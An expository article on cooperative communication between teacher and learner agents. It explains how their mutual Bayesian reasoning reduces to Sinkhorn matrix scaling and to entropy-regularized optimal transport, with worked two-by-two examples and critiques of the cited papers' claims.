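# Optimal transport and Sinkhorn scaling in cooperative communication

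## Teachers who choose examples and learners who know it

In cooperative communication, two agents both want the communication to succeed. The teacher knows something and picks examples to convey it. The learner knows that the teacher picked those examples to help, and so infers more from them. Researchers have used this idea to model parents teaching children, speakers choosing their words, and people showing machines what they want.

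Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a small example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person has either a low shape or a tall one in mind, and the robot does not know which. Two blocks are already stacked. The person can put the next block beside them, which fits either shape, or on top, which fits only the tall one.

If the person puts the block on top of the stack, the robot can tell that they want the tall shape. If they put it beside the stack, the move fits both shapes, so a robot that assumes the person is simply building stays unsure. If the robot instead assumes the person is helping it, it can infer that they probably want the low shape, because someone who wanted the tall one could have shown this by putting the block on top. A person who expects the robot to reason this way has even more reason to put the block on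 top when they want the tall shape, which makes the robot's inference safer.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows the same pattern with a footpath. A robot knows it may walk on pavement and must learn from a person's route whether it may also walk on grass. Only a route over the grass settles this, because a route over the pavement fits both answers. When grass is allowed, a person who only wants to reach the goal takes the two routes equally often, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass.

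In both cases, each party's best choice depends on what the other will do. Working out where this circular reasoning ends takes a little probability theory.

### Bayes' rule and where examples come from

The possible answers (low shape, tall shape) are *hypotheses*, and the things the learner observes (block beside, block on top) are *data*. Bayes' rule gives the belief a learner should hold in a hypothesis h after seeing a datum d:

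P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the *prior*, the learner's belief in h before seeing the datum. P(d | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the datum if h is true. P(h | d) is the *posterior*, the learner's belief in h after seeing the datum. The denominator sums over all hypotheses h′ so that the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose the robot gives each shape a prior of 1/2. A person who is simply building and wants the low shape always puts the block beside the stack, so that move has a likelihood of 1. A person who wants the tall shape has no reason to prefer either move, and puts the block there half the time. After seeing the block go beside the stack, the robot raises its belief in the low shape to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If its prior for the low shape is 1/4 instead, the same move raises its belief only to 0.4. The robot then still considers the tall shape more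 likely, even though the person wants the low one and made a correct move.

Bayes' rule does not specify the likelihood, which depends on how the data were generated. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three ways this can happen. For example, a speaker might have the concept "cat" in mind. Under *weak sampling*, the speaker picks any object in the room at random, perhaps a desk, and says whether it is a cat. Because the choice doesn't depend on the concept, the labelled object counts equally for every concept it fits. Under *strong sampling*, the speaker picks at random among the cats. An example then counts more for a smaller concept than for a larger one, because the smaller concept has fewer examples to pick from. Under *pedagogical sampling*, the speaker favours the examples that would best lead the listener to "cat" and away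 from concepts the listener might confuse with it.

Only pedagogical sampling makes the likelihood depend on the learner. The learner needs to know how the teacher chooses examples to apply Bayes' rule, and the teacher chooses them by predicting what the learner will conclude.

### One table for both agents

Both agents start from a table of non-negative numbers, the *data–hypothesis matrix* M. It has a row for each datum and a column for each hypothesis, and each entry measures how well that datum fits that hypothesis before either agent reasons about the other. A zero means the datum rules the hypothesis out.

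Two priors go with the table. The *hypothesis prior* c gives the initial probability of each column. The *data prior* r gives the teacher's initial readiness to pick each row, which may be low for an example that is hard to produce. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls the matrix and the two priors together the *common ground*, and assumes that teacher and learner share all of it. In the examples here, both priors are uniform.

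The learner reads the table by rows. A datum has arrived, and the question is how to divide belief among the hypotheses, so the learner divides each entry in the row by the row's total. Doing this for every row is *row normalization*, and it produces a matrix L whose entries are the learner's posteriors P(h | d). The teacher reads the same table by columns. The hypothesis is fixed, and the question is which datum to pick, so the teacher divides each entry in the column by the column's total. This *column normalization* produces a matrix T whose entries are the selection probabilities P(d | h). (Unequal priors add one step: the learner first multiplies each column by its hypothesis's prior, and the teacher first multiplies each row by its datum's prior.)

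A *literal learner* normalizes the rows of M once, and a *literal teacher* normalizes the columns once, without either reasoning about the other.

Two small matrices illustrate most of the theory. Every entry is positive in Example A, while in Example B datum d2 rules out hypothesis h1.

| | M: h1 | M: h2 | Literal L: h1 | Literal L: h2 | Literal T: h1 | Literal T: h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
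| Example A, d1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Example A, d2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Example B, d1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Example B, d2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Example B represents the block game if d1 is the block beside the stack, d2 is the block on top, h1 is the low shape and h2 is the tall shape. It also represents the footpath case if the data are pavement and grass and the hypotheses are "grass forbidden" and "grass allowed".

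Example A is closer to what happens when people make mistakes. Milli and Dragan's model of a person who is not teaching picks each demonstration with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This probability is never zero, so seeing a demonstration that is bad under a hypothesis counts against that hypothesis without excluding it. Lazarski and Fisac's model includes a "rationality" parameter that sets how strongly the person favours good moves. As it grows without bound, the probability of a bad move shrinks to zero. A zero in the matrix therefore makes the strong assumption that the person never makes a mistake.

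The word "literal" has a second meaning in this literature, and the two kinds of literal learner can reach different probabilities. In Example B, a literal learner who sees d1 gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. The robot in the earlier calculation saw the same move and reached 2/3, because it first worked out how a literal person would choose (the columns of T) and then applied Bayes' rule to those probabilities. Milli and Dragan call this the "literal robot", even though it reasons one step about the other agent. In Example A the two learners agree because the columns of M already add up to 1.

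### Scoring how well the message gets through

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, measure success with a single number, the *cooperative index*:

CI = (1 / number of hypotheses) × Σ L × T, summed over all cells

Suppose the teacher means h1. The teacher picks d1 with the probability in T's first cell, and the learner, seeing d1, infers h1 with the probability in L's first cell. Multiply these two probabilities, do the same for every other datum, and add the products to get the chance that the learner infers h1 when the teacher means h1. The index averages this chance over the hypotheses.

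It runs from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues illustrate the scale with a teacher who always uses d1 for h1 and d2 for h2. If the learner reads the data the same way, the index is 1. If the learner has the two the wrong way round, it is 0. If the learner splits belief evenly whatever arrives, it is 1/2, so with two hypotheses 1/2 is the score for learning nothing. (Strictly, Yang and colleagues call the sum a "transmission index" for an arbitrary L and T, and keep "cooperative index" for its value once mutual reasoning has settled. One name will do for both, with "literal" in front where the agents are literal.)

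For Example A the literal index is (0.8 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.333 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 2 = 0.583. For Example B it is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 0.625, so neither index is far above 1/2.

In Example B, the average hides a difference between the two hypotheses. A teacher who means h2 is understood with probability 0.75, because half the time they happen to pick the datum that identifies h2 with certainty. A teacher who means h1 is understood with probability 0.5 and has no better datum than d1 to offer. The result for h1 can improve only if the learner interprets d1 differently, and the learner has reason to do so only if teachers who mean h2 stop using d1.

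The index is also slightly harsh, because the learner's score is the belief placed on the right answer, as if the learner drew a guess at random from the posterior. With the same beliefs, a learner in Example A who always bet on the more probable hypothesis would be right 80% of the time for h1 and 60% for h2, or 70% on average.

### From teaching games to a mathematical theory

The theory began in cognitive science. In 2008, Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman proposed a model of teaching and tested it with "teaching games", in which people play the teacher, the learner or both. As *Prior expectations in pedagogical situations* (Shafto, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) explains, the learner in this model assumes that the teacher picks each datum in proportion to how strongly it would make the learner believe the right hypothesis, rather than at random. The learner can therefore draw stronger conclusions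 from the same data. The 2010 experiments also showed that the prior can depend on the setting. Students who had to choose between two teachers leaned towards the one who taught the more general fact, but leaned the other way when the same two people were described as "talking". The effect was small, well under one point on a scale from −10 to 10.

The fullest early test is the rectangle game that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths ran with 73 undergraduates. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points, which the computer labels as inside or outside. A learner sees labelled points and draws the rectangle. Random sampling would scatter the points, but the model predicts inside points at the corners and outside points just beyond the edge, since those rule out as many other rectangles as possible. People's choices closely matched this prediction. Per unit of area, 87% of the inside points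 were in corners, and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge.

When learners were given two points inside a rectangle and told that a teacher had chosen them, they drew rectangles with those points in the corners. Learners who had picked the points themselves did not tend to do this. However, no participant had an actual partner, and the points that the "taught" learners saw came from patterns the experimenters had set up. The game is therefore good evidence of what people expect of a teacher, but much weaker evidence of how well two real people would do together.

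The same paper works through a small version by hand, with six line segments as hypotheses and twelve pairs of labelled points as data. Each segment fits exactly three of the pairs. For one segment, two of the three pairs each also fit one other segment, so a learner who assumes random sampling gives the segment a probability of 1/2 after seeing either of them. The third pair fits only that segment and gives it a probability of 1. A teacher who picks pairs in proportion to these probabilities uses the third pair half the time, compared with a third of the time under random choice. But a learner who knows this should interpret all three pairs differently, which changes what the teacher should pick. Shafto and colleagues repeat the calculation until the probabilities stop changing.

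Yang and colleagues asked when this kind of cooperation helps. They recognized the repeated calculation as a matrix procedure that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp had analysed in 1967, so they could prove theorems where earlier work had relied on simulations. Their results assumed uniform priors. Wang and colleagues extended the account to arbitrary priors and connected it to optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least cost. They also argued that many separate models from linguistics, psychology and robotics are the same calculation, stopped after a step or two.

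Robotics researchers came to the problem through the *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game under the name in its title. Since the robot does well only by finding out what the human wants, the human has a reason to choose actions that reveal it, and the robot has a reason to interpret those actions as chosen for that purpose.

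Milli and Dragan explain how the two lines of work connect. If a person gives demonstrations and both parties are scored on how accurately the robot identifies the reward, the problem is cooperative inference, with demonstrations as data and reward functions as hypotheses. If the robot acts instead and both parties are scored on the reward it collects, the problem is a standard assistance game. Each possible reward function adds a column to the matrix. Most early assistance games had around ten or fewer possible rewards, while the one in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400.

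## The fixed point of mutual reasoning and how alternating normalization reaches it

Once both agents reason about each other, the learner's table L and the teacher's table T each depend on the other. Yang and colleagues write this as two equations and define *cooperative inference* as a pair of tables that satisfies both:

L(h | d) = T(d | h) c(h) / Σ T(d | h′) c(h′)

T(d | h) = L(h | d) r(d) / Σ L(h | d′) r(d′)

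The upper equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows exactly how the teacher chooses data, with the sum running over all hypotheses h′. The lower equation has the same form with the roles exchanged, and its sum runs over all data d′. In it, the teacher picks each datum with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in h times the datum's prior. A pair of tables that satisfies both equations is a *fixed point*, because recalculating either table from the other leaves it unchanged.

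### Normalizing rows and columns in turn

We can look for a fixed point by substituting M for T in the upper equation, then the resulting L into the lower one, then the resulting T back into the upper one, and continuing until the numbers stop changing. With uniform priors, c(h) is the same in every term of the upper equation, so it cancels, leaving an entry of T divided by its row total. In the lower equation, r(d) cancels in the same way, leaving an entry of L divided by its column total. The agents' mutual reasoning therefore amounts to normalizing the rows of M, then the columns of the result, then the rows again, and so on.

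This procedure is called the *Sinkhorn iteration*, after Richard Sinkhorn, who proved in 1964 that it always converges for a square matrix of positive numbers. Rowland and Wu (2024), in *The entries of the Sinkhorn limit of an m × n matrix*, trace a more general version to 1937, when Kruithof used it to predict telephone traffic. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) lists other independent discoveries, including Deming and Stephan's in 1940 and Stone's in 1962. Statisticians call it iterative proportional fitting, and economists call it the RAS method. Idel (2016), in *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form*, writes that one researcher had reportedly collected more than 400 papers on the subject by 1989.

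In Example A, dividing each row of M by its total gives the rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 3/4). The columns now sum to 11/12 and 13/12, so the teacher divides by those totals and gets the columns (8/11, 3/11) and (4/13, 9/13). This changes the row sums to about 1.035 and 0.965, so the learner normalizes the rows again, and each correction is smaller than the one before.

| Round | A: belief in h1 after d1 | A: use of d1 for h1 | A: index | B: belief in h1 after d1 | B: use of d1 for h2 | B: index |
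|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.587 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.588 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 5/6 | 1/7 | 0.857 |
| Limit | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.588 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the limit of Example A, both the rows and the columns add up to 1, so L and T are the same table. A two-by-two table with those totals must have the form [[p, 1−p], [1−p, p]], and only p remains to be found. The *cross-product ratio* ρ supplies it. This is the product of the entries on one diagonal divided by the product on the other:

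ρ = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6

Normalization never changes ρ, as explained below, so the limit must also satisfy p² / (1−p)² = 6. Taking square roots gives p = √6 / (1 + √6) = 0.710.

The cooperative index at the limit is p² + (1−p)² = 0.588, compared with 0.583 for the literal agents, so mutual reasoning gains them only half a percentage point. Its main effect is to even out how reliably the teacher signals each hypothesis. A literal teacher uses d1 for h1 80% of the time and d2 for h2 60% of the time, and at the fixed point both figures are 71%. A learner who always bet on the more probable hypothesis would be right 71% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the literal learner.

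In the block game of Example B, by contrast, the robot's belief that the person wants the low shape, after seeing the block go beside the stack, rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6. Yang and colleagues give the general formula for this belief after k rounds as 1 − 1/(2k). The index after k rounds is 2k/(2k+1), which tends to 1.

This happens because dividing the zero in the table by a row or column total leaves it at zero, so the block on top always identifies the tall shape with certainty. People who want that shape therefore use the ambiguous move less in every round, and the robot reads it with growing confidence as a sign of the low shape. In Example A, no datum ever becomes certain, so neither agent has a certain inference to reason from.

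An entry close to zero has the same effect, but weaker. If both agents allow that the block might go on top even when the person wants the low shape, so the zero in Example B becomes 0.01, the index rises from 0.620 for literal agents to 0.835 at the fixed point. With 0.1 in that cell, it rises only from 0.584 to 0.635, because large gains require data that rule out hypotheses or very nearly do.

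### Why the cross-product ratio fixes the limit

Normalizing a row multiplies every entry in it by the same number, and normalizing a column does the same for the column. After any number of rounds, the entry in row i and column j is therefore x_i M_ij y_j, where x_i collects all the factors applied to the row and y_j all those applied to the column. For a two-by-two table, the cross-product ratio becomes

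(x₁M₁₁y₁ × x₂M₂₂y₂) / (x₁M₁₂y₂ × x₂M₂₁y₁) = M₁₁M₂₂ / (M₁₂M₂₁)

*Global Sinkhorn Convergence and Spectral Stability of Matrix Scaling* (2026) explains that this holds because each factor occurs once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel.

The argument carries over to larger square tables. A *diagonal* of an n × n table is a choice of n cells with exactly one in each row and one in each column, and it is *positive* if none of those cells is zero. Scaling multiplies the product along every diagonal by each x_i once and each y_j once, so the ratio between the products along any two positive diagonals stays the same. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2019) proves that, with uniform priors, two square tables that each have a positive diagonal reach the same limit exactly when they have the same positive diagonals and the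 same ratios between the products along them.

There is a geometric way to see this in the two-by-two case. Divide the table by its grand total, so that its four entries add up to 1. All tables of this kind fill a tetrahedron, with one corner for each cell. The tables with a cross-product ratio of 6 form a curved surface inside it. The tables with the right row and column totals form a straight line segment, because fixing the top-left entry determines the other three. Moving along the segment, the top-left and bottom-right entries grow while the other two shrink, so the ratio climbs from zero to infinity and passes 6 exactly once. Each normalization slides the table along the surface towards the point where it meets the segment. As Wang and colleagues explain, the same holds for larger tables: the limit is the only point shared by the tables with M's ratios and the tables with the right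 totals. (In Example B the denominator of the ratio is zero, and the iteration heads for the end of the segment.)

The fixed point depends only on the ratios, so multiplying a whole row or column of M by a constant doesn't change it. The table with rows (6, 1) and (1, 1) has the same limit as Example A. The limit is also the same whichever agent starts. In Example B, a robot that begins from a literal person's choices assigns the low shape probability 2/3, then 4/5, then 6/7. The two kinds of literal learner, who disagreed at 1/2 and 2/3, end up with the same belief. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that a teacher who misjudges how many steps ahead the learner is thinking will still arrive at the same plan, provided the teacher runs the calculation to convergence.

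The simple formula for p, which Rowland and Wu credit to Nathanson, applies only to two-by-two tables. They prove that each entry of the limit of a positive three-by-three table solves a polynomial equation of degree 6 or less, and they conjecture that the degree is generally 20 for four-by-four tables. In practice, people find the limit by running the iteration.

### Unequal priors

With unequal priors, the row totals should equal r and the column totals should equal c. The learner's step divides each row by its total and multiplies it by r(d), and the teacher's step does the same to each column with c(h). Wang and colleagues give an example that converges after one step, in which both priors are (3/8, 5/8) and the table has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/4, 1). Rescaling the rows gives (1/4, 1/8) and (1/8, 1/2), whose columns already add up to 3/8 and 5/8.

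To see why this solves the two Bayes equations, let J(d, h) = T(d | h) c(h), the probability that the teacher means h and picks d. The columns of J add up to c automatically, because the columns of T add up to 1. Let q(d) be the total of row d, which is how often the teacher really uses that datum. The learner's equation then becomes L(h | d) = J(d, h) / q(d). Substituting this into the teacher's equation and multiplying both sides by c(h) gives

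J(d, h) = J(d, h) × r(d)/q(d) × c(h)/s(h)

where s(h) is the sum in the teacher's equation. Wherever J(d, h) is not zero, it cancels, leaving

q(d)/r(d) = c(h)/s(h)

The left side depends only on the row and the right side only on the column, so their common value is the same for any two non-zero cells in the same row or column. Suppose that J's *support*, the set of its non-zero cells, is connected, meaning that one can get from any non-zero cell to any other by moving along rows and columns and stopping only on non-zero cells. Then the value is the same throughout the table, and q(d) is a fixed multiple of r(d). Since q and r both add up to 1, that multiple is 1. J therefore has row totals r and column totals c, so it is a *transport plan*, a joint distribution with prescribed totals. Conversely, dividing the rows of any such plan by r and its columns by c gives a pair of tables that solves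 both equations. Wang and colleagues rearrange the equations in much the same way to prove their Proposition 3, which extends cooperative inference to arbitrary priors.

At a connected fixed point, the data prior r determines how often the teacher uses each datum overall, which is a bigger role than "initial readiness to pick each row" suggests. In the block game, if the robot gives the low shape a prior of 1/4 and the two moves have equal data priors, the person must put the block beside the stack half the time. People who want the low shape account for only a quarter, so people who want the tall shape have to make up the rest. The robot's belief in the low shape after that move settles at 1/2, and the index at 2/3. The perfect result in Example B depended on the low shape having a prior of at least 1/2, enough to fill the whole quota for the ambiguous move. Real builders have no such quota,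 so this feature of the model is a reason for caution.

The proof needed a connected support, and a diagonal table shows why. Suppose d1 fits only h1 and d2 fits only h2, with data prior (1/2, 1/2) and hypothesis prior (3/4, 1/4). The teacher can use only one datum for each hypothesis, and the learner can infer the hypothesis from it with certainty, so setting L and T both to [[1, 0], [0, 1]] satisfies both Bayes equations. Yet J has row totals of 3/4 and 1/4, and no plan confined to the two diagonal cells could have both priors as its totals, because the single entry in the first row would have to equal both 1/2 and 3/4. As Idel describes, scaling can reach prescribed totals only if some matrix with the same pattern of zeros has them. Here the rescaled table alternates between the two sets of totals forever, while the probabilities that the agents act on never change. Wang and colleagues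 state Proposition 3 for arbitrary priors without a condition on the support, so it needs this qualification.

The exception can also arise in tables that do not start out diagonal. If the robot in the block game gives the low shape a prior of 3/4, the iteration drives the ambiguous entry to zero and ends at the same diagonal solution. The exception can also arise with uniform priors when the numbers of data and hypotheses differ. Suppose d1 fits only h1, and d2 fits both h2 and h3. A teacher who means each hypothesis equally often will use d2 two-thirds of the time, even though the data prior gives it a probability of one half. In such cases L and T are different tables. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto show that the rows and columns can then be sorted into separate blocks, each of which behaves like a small communication problem.

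### When communication is perfect

Yang and colleagues proved that, for uniform priors and a square table with at least one positive diagonal, the index reaches 1 exactly when the table has only one positive diagonal. Example A has two positive diagonals, while Example B has one because its other diagonal contains the zero.

Half of the proof is about the limit, where L and T are the same table, so the index is the sum of that table's squared entries divided by n. The entries in each row add up to 1, and their squares add up to 1 only if one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. A perfect index of 1 therefore requires each datum to stand for exactly one hypothesis.

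The other half shows that an entry on a positive diagonal cannot shrink to zero. After the learner's step, each row sums to 1, so the column totals average 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product of those totals is at most 1. Dividing each column by its total therefore cannot lower the product of the entries along a diagonal, and neither can the learner's next step. In Example A, the product along the main diagonal rises from 0.500 to 0.504. Since no entry exceeds 1 and the product never falls, every entry on the diagonal stays above some positive number. A table with two positive diagonals therefore keeps both in the limit, so some datum remains ambiguous.

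A matrix has exactly one positive diagonal if and only if its rows and columns can be reordered to make it *triangular*, with a positive main diagonal and zeros below it. This means some datum must fit only one hypothesis. After setting that pair aside, another datum must fit only one of the remaining hypotheses, and so on. With ten hypotheses and ten data, at least 45 of the 100 cells must be zero.

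Yang and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with a simple example. A learner must find the number, 1, 2 or 3, at which labels switch from negative to positive. The teacher says that 0 is negative and that one of these three numbers is positive. If the teacher names 1, the threshold must be 1. If the teacher names 2, it could be 1 or 2, and if the teacher names 3, it could be any of the three. If the learner takes these statements literally, a teacher who always picks the best one scores only 0.611. Mutual reasoning raises the score to 1 because the table showing which thresholds fit each statement is triangular. A learner who hears that 3 is positive concludes that the threshold is 3, because a helpful teacher with a lower threshold would have named a lower number.

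The index can still be fairly high when a table has more than one positive diagonal. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto proved that a table of any size with d positive diagonals has an index of at least 1/d. In one of their three-by-three examples, d2 fits only h2, while d1 and d3 each fit h1 and h3 equally well. The index is 2/3, above the guaranteed 1/2, because the agents always communicate h2 correctly but can only guess between h1 and h3. How well d1 and d3 also fit h2 doesn't affect the result, because those cells lie on no positive diagonal and the iteration removes them.

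The requirement for zeros affects the choice of statistical model. Yang and colleagues tested this with a teacher conveying whether a set of noisy points comes from a straight line or a parabola. The teacher can show four points, which both curves fit equally well, or six, which the parabola fits better. If the noise is bounded, six points can rule out the straight line, and the table has the same pattern as Example B. For any height of the parabola, the index then reaches 1 at some spread of the points. With normally distributed noise, or noise with fatter tails, even a very bad fit has a small probability, so the table has no zeros and the index stays below 1 however clearly the points curve.

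## Why the fixed point is an entropy-regularized transport plan

The two Bayes equations describe how each agent behaves, but not what the pair achieves by doing so. Wang and colleagues showed that the fixed point also solves the entropy-regularized optimal transport problem. Mutual reasoning therefore minimizes that problem's objective, which is different from the chance of being misunderstood.

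### From piles of earth to transport plans

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. His question led to the field of optimal transport, which compares distributions by "asking how mass should move" (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*).

Monge required all the earth from any one spot to go to a single destination, which is sometimes impossible. If two piles hold 3/4 and 1/4 of the earth and two holes take 1/2 each, the larger pile has to supply both holes. In the 1940s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed such splitting, so a solution became a transport plan P, whose entry P_ij is the amount moved from pile j to hole i. If moving one unit between them costs C_ij, the best plan minimizes the total cost Σ C_ij P_ij.

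In cooperative communication, the transport plan P moves probability from hypotheses to data. Each hypothesis h supplies c(h), each datum d receives r(d), and the amount moved from h to d, P(d, h), is the probability that the teacher means h and picks d.

The cheapest plan tends to be close to deterministic. For an n × n table, there is always a best plan with at most 2n − 1 non-zero entries, so most hypotheses go to only one or two data. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, added a term that favours more spread-out plans:

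minimize Σ C_ij P_ij − (1/λ) H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P_ij log P_ij

H is the *entropy* of the plan. Among plans with totals r and c, it is highest when datum and hypothesis are independent, so that the datum carries no information about the hypothesis. A large λ gives the cost more weight and makes the plan nearly deterministic.

Cuturi wanted speed as well as smoother plans. Exact methods took more than a few seconds to compare two distributions over a few hundred categories, and Sinkhorn scaling was several orders of magnitude faster. It also classified handwritten digits better than exact transport did, even though its transport costs were still about 10% too high at large λ. Cuturi credits transportation planners with the earlier idea of using an entropy penalty, and *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) traces such penalties in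 similar problems to Erwin Schrödinger in 1931.

### Deriving the best plan

To find the minimizer, introduce a multiplier a_i for each row total and b_j for each column total. This gives the Lagrangian

Σ C_ij P_ij + (1/λ) Σ P_ij log P_ij + Σ a_i (Σ_j P_ij − r_i) + Σ b_j (Σ_i P_ij − c_j)

Setting its derivative with respect to P_ij to zero gives

C_ij + (1/λ)(log P_ij + 1) + a_i + b_j = 0

and solving for P_ij gives

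P_ij = exp(−½ − λa_i) × exp(−λC_ij) × exp(−½ − λb_j)

The left factor, x_i, depends only on the row, and the right factor, y_j, depends only on the column, so the plan is diag(x) exp(−λC) diag(y), with the exponential taken entry by entry. Sinkhorn scaling computes this plan by rescaling the rows and columns of exp(−λC) until they have the right totals. Because the objective is strictly convex, the plan is its unique minimizer.

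The earlier example with priors (3/8, 5/8) comes from a problem of this kind. In *Supplementary Text of A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues start from a cost matrix C with rows (0, ⅓ log 2) and (⅔ log 2, 0) and set λ to 3, which makes exp(−λC) the table from that example.

The main paper by Wang and colleagues defines H(P) without the minus sign. Taken literally, this definition would favor low entropy and lead to one of the near-deterministic plans. The omission must be a misprint, because a later formula in the same paper has the right sign.

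The derivation assumes finite costs. A zero in the data–hypothesis matrix corresponds to an infinite cost, so a plan cannot put any mass in that cell. In Example B with uniform priors, the only plan that avoids the zero cell pairs d1 with h1 and d2 with h2, so it is the best plan whatever the other three costs are.

### Surprisal as the cost of a message

What does it cost to use datum d for hypothesis h? Wang and colleagues give the teacher the cost

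C(d, h) = −log L(h | d) + S(d)

The quantity −log L(h | d) is the learner's *surprisal* at h. It is zero if the learner is certain of h after seeing d, and infinite if d rules h out. In Example A, the literal learner's surprisal at h1 is 0.41 after d1 and 1.39 after d2 (using natural logarithms). S(d) is the cost of producing d, such as the effort of balancing a block on top of a stack. The learner's cost has the same form: −log T(d | h) plus an amount that depends on the hypothesis.

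When λ = 1, exp(−C) is L(h | d) multiplied by exp(−S(d)). For a literal learner, this product is M with its rows rescaled, so it has the same Sinkhorn limit as M. The best transport plan is therefore the fixed point of mutual reasoning.

This looks circular because the teacher's costs depend on how the learner interprets the data, which in turn depends on the teacher's plan. In ordinary transport problems, the costs, such as distances on a map, are known from the start.

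The circularity is harmless because the row and column totals are fixed. Every allowed plan puts a total probability of r(d) in row d, so adding an amount f(d) to every cost in each row d adds the same amount, Σ r(d) f(d), to the cost of every plan. The best plan therefore stays the same. The same holds for amounts added to columns.

Each further step of reasoning only rescales the learner's table, and taking logarithms turns the scaling factors into amounts added to the costs. In Example A, the costs for a literal learner and a learner who has reasoned for two rounds differ in every cell. But for both learners, the two diagonal costs sum to log 6 less than the other two, so the best plan is the same. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) makes a similar point about the general problem: the entropy term can measure a plan against any product of a row distribution and a column distribution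 with the same support without changing the solution.

The same argument shows that the teacher's effort S(d) has no effect on the plan. In Example A with uniform priors, a teacher who finds d2 ten times as laborious as d1 still has to use d2 half the time. Wang and colleagues' proof for arbitrary priors assumes that S(d) is proportional to the logarithm of the data prior, but this assumption is unnecessary because any S(d) would give the same plan. Effort matters only if it changes r itself. For instance, setting r(d) proportional to exp(−S(d)) would make the teacher use laborious data less often.

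When Wang and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a reviewer came close to raising this issue. The reviewer noted that some of the models the paper unifies include costs and others don't, and asked which parts of the transport problem each model needs. A table in the published paper gives each model's depth of reasoning and value of λ, but not its costs.

### The plan closest to the shared table

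At λ = 1 the objective has a simpler form. Using −log M as the cost, which is allowed because row and column amounts don't matter, it becomes

−Σ P_ij log M_ij + Σ P_ij log P_ij = Σ P_ij log (P_ij / M_ij)

The right-hand side is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of P from M. Dividing M by its grand total shifts the objective only by a constant, and the divergence is then zero if P and M are equal and positive otherwise. The fixed point is therefore the plan closest to M, by this measure, among those with the prescribed totals. The agents correct the totals of M while changing its entries as little as possible.

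Wang and colleagues also describe the plan as a maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose someone records many pairs of data and hypotheses, and fits a model in which each pair has probability x_i M_ij y_j. The records affect the fit only through how often each datum and each hypothesis occurs. The likelihood is highest when the model's row and column totals match those frequencies, so the best fit is M scaled to them.

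This is a sound reason for using Sinkhorn scaling to update a table, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that cooperative communication is provably effective at "maximizing likelihood of belief transmission". The likelihood in the theorem is the probability of the records under a model, not the probability that a learner ends up with the teacher's belief.

Another objection in review was that earlier papers had already connected cooperative inference to Sinkhorn scaling. Wang and colleagues replied that those papers cover the case λ = 1, and that the transport view adds arbitrary priors, other values of λ, and proofs about how the plan responds to small changes in the common ground. They describe what is new fairly, but none of these additions shows that agents at the fixed point communicate as well as they could.

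### What "optimal" means here

"Optimal" has two meanings in this literature. Yang and colleagues call cooperative inference optimal when the cooperative index is 1, while Wang and colleagues call a plan optimal when it minimizes the regularized cost. Example A shows how much the two meanings can differ. The table below compares three plans with uniform totals, using the literal learner's surprisal as the cost and λ = 1.

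| Plan | Use of d1 for h1 | Expected surprisal | Entropy | Surprisal minus entropy | Cooperative index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data chosen at random | 0.5 | 0.795 | 1.386 | −0.592 | 0.5 |
| Fixed point | 0.710 | 0.606 | 1.295 | −0.689 | 0.588 |
| One datum per hypothesis | 1 | 0.347 | 0.693 | −0.347 | 1 |

The plan in the bottom row has the lowest expected surprisal, and if both agents adopted it, the learner would always understand the teacher. But it has so little entropy that it scores the worst of the three on the regularized objective.

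When the totals are fixed, rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing the *mutual information* between datum and hypothesis, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information equals H(r) + H(c) − H(P), and only the last term varies between plans. Each datum conveys one bit under the bottom plan but only 0.13 bits at the fixed point. This is odd for a theory of communication, since the objective penalizes the information that passes between the agents. Cuturi could justify the entropy term because it made computation faster. A model of a teacher needs a different justification, such as that choosing precisely takes effort.

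A reviewer also complained that the paper ignored game theory. Wang and colleagues answered that they knew of no game-theoretic approach that did well for both human and machine communication. In Example A, the fixed point is not an equilibrium of a game in which both agents are scored on being understood, because the teacher can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Against the fixed-point learner, a teacher who always uses d1 for h1 and d2 for h2 raises the index from 0.588 to 0.710. If the learner then noticed the change, the index would rise to 1.

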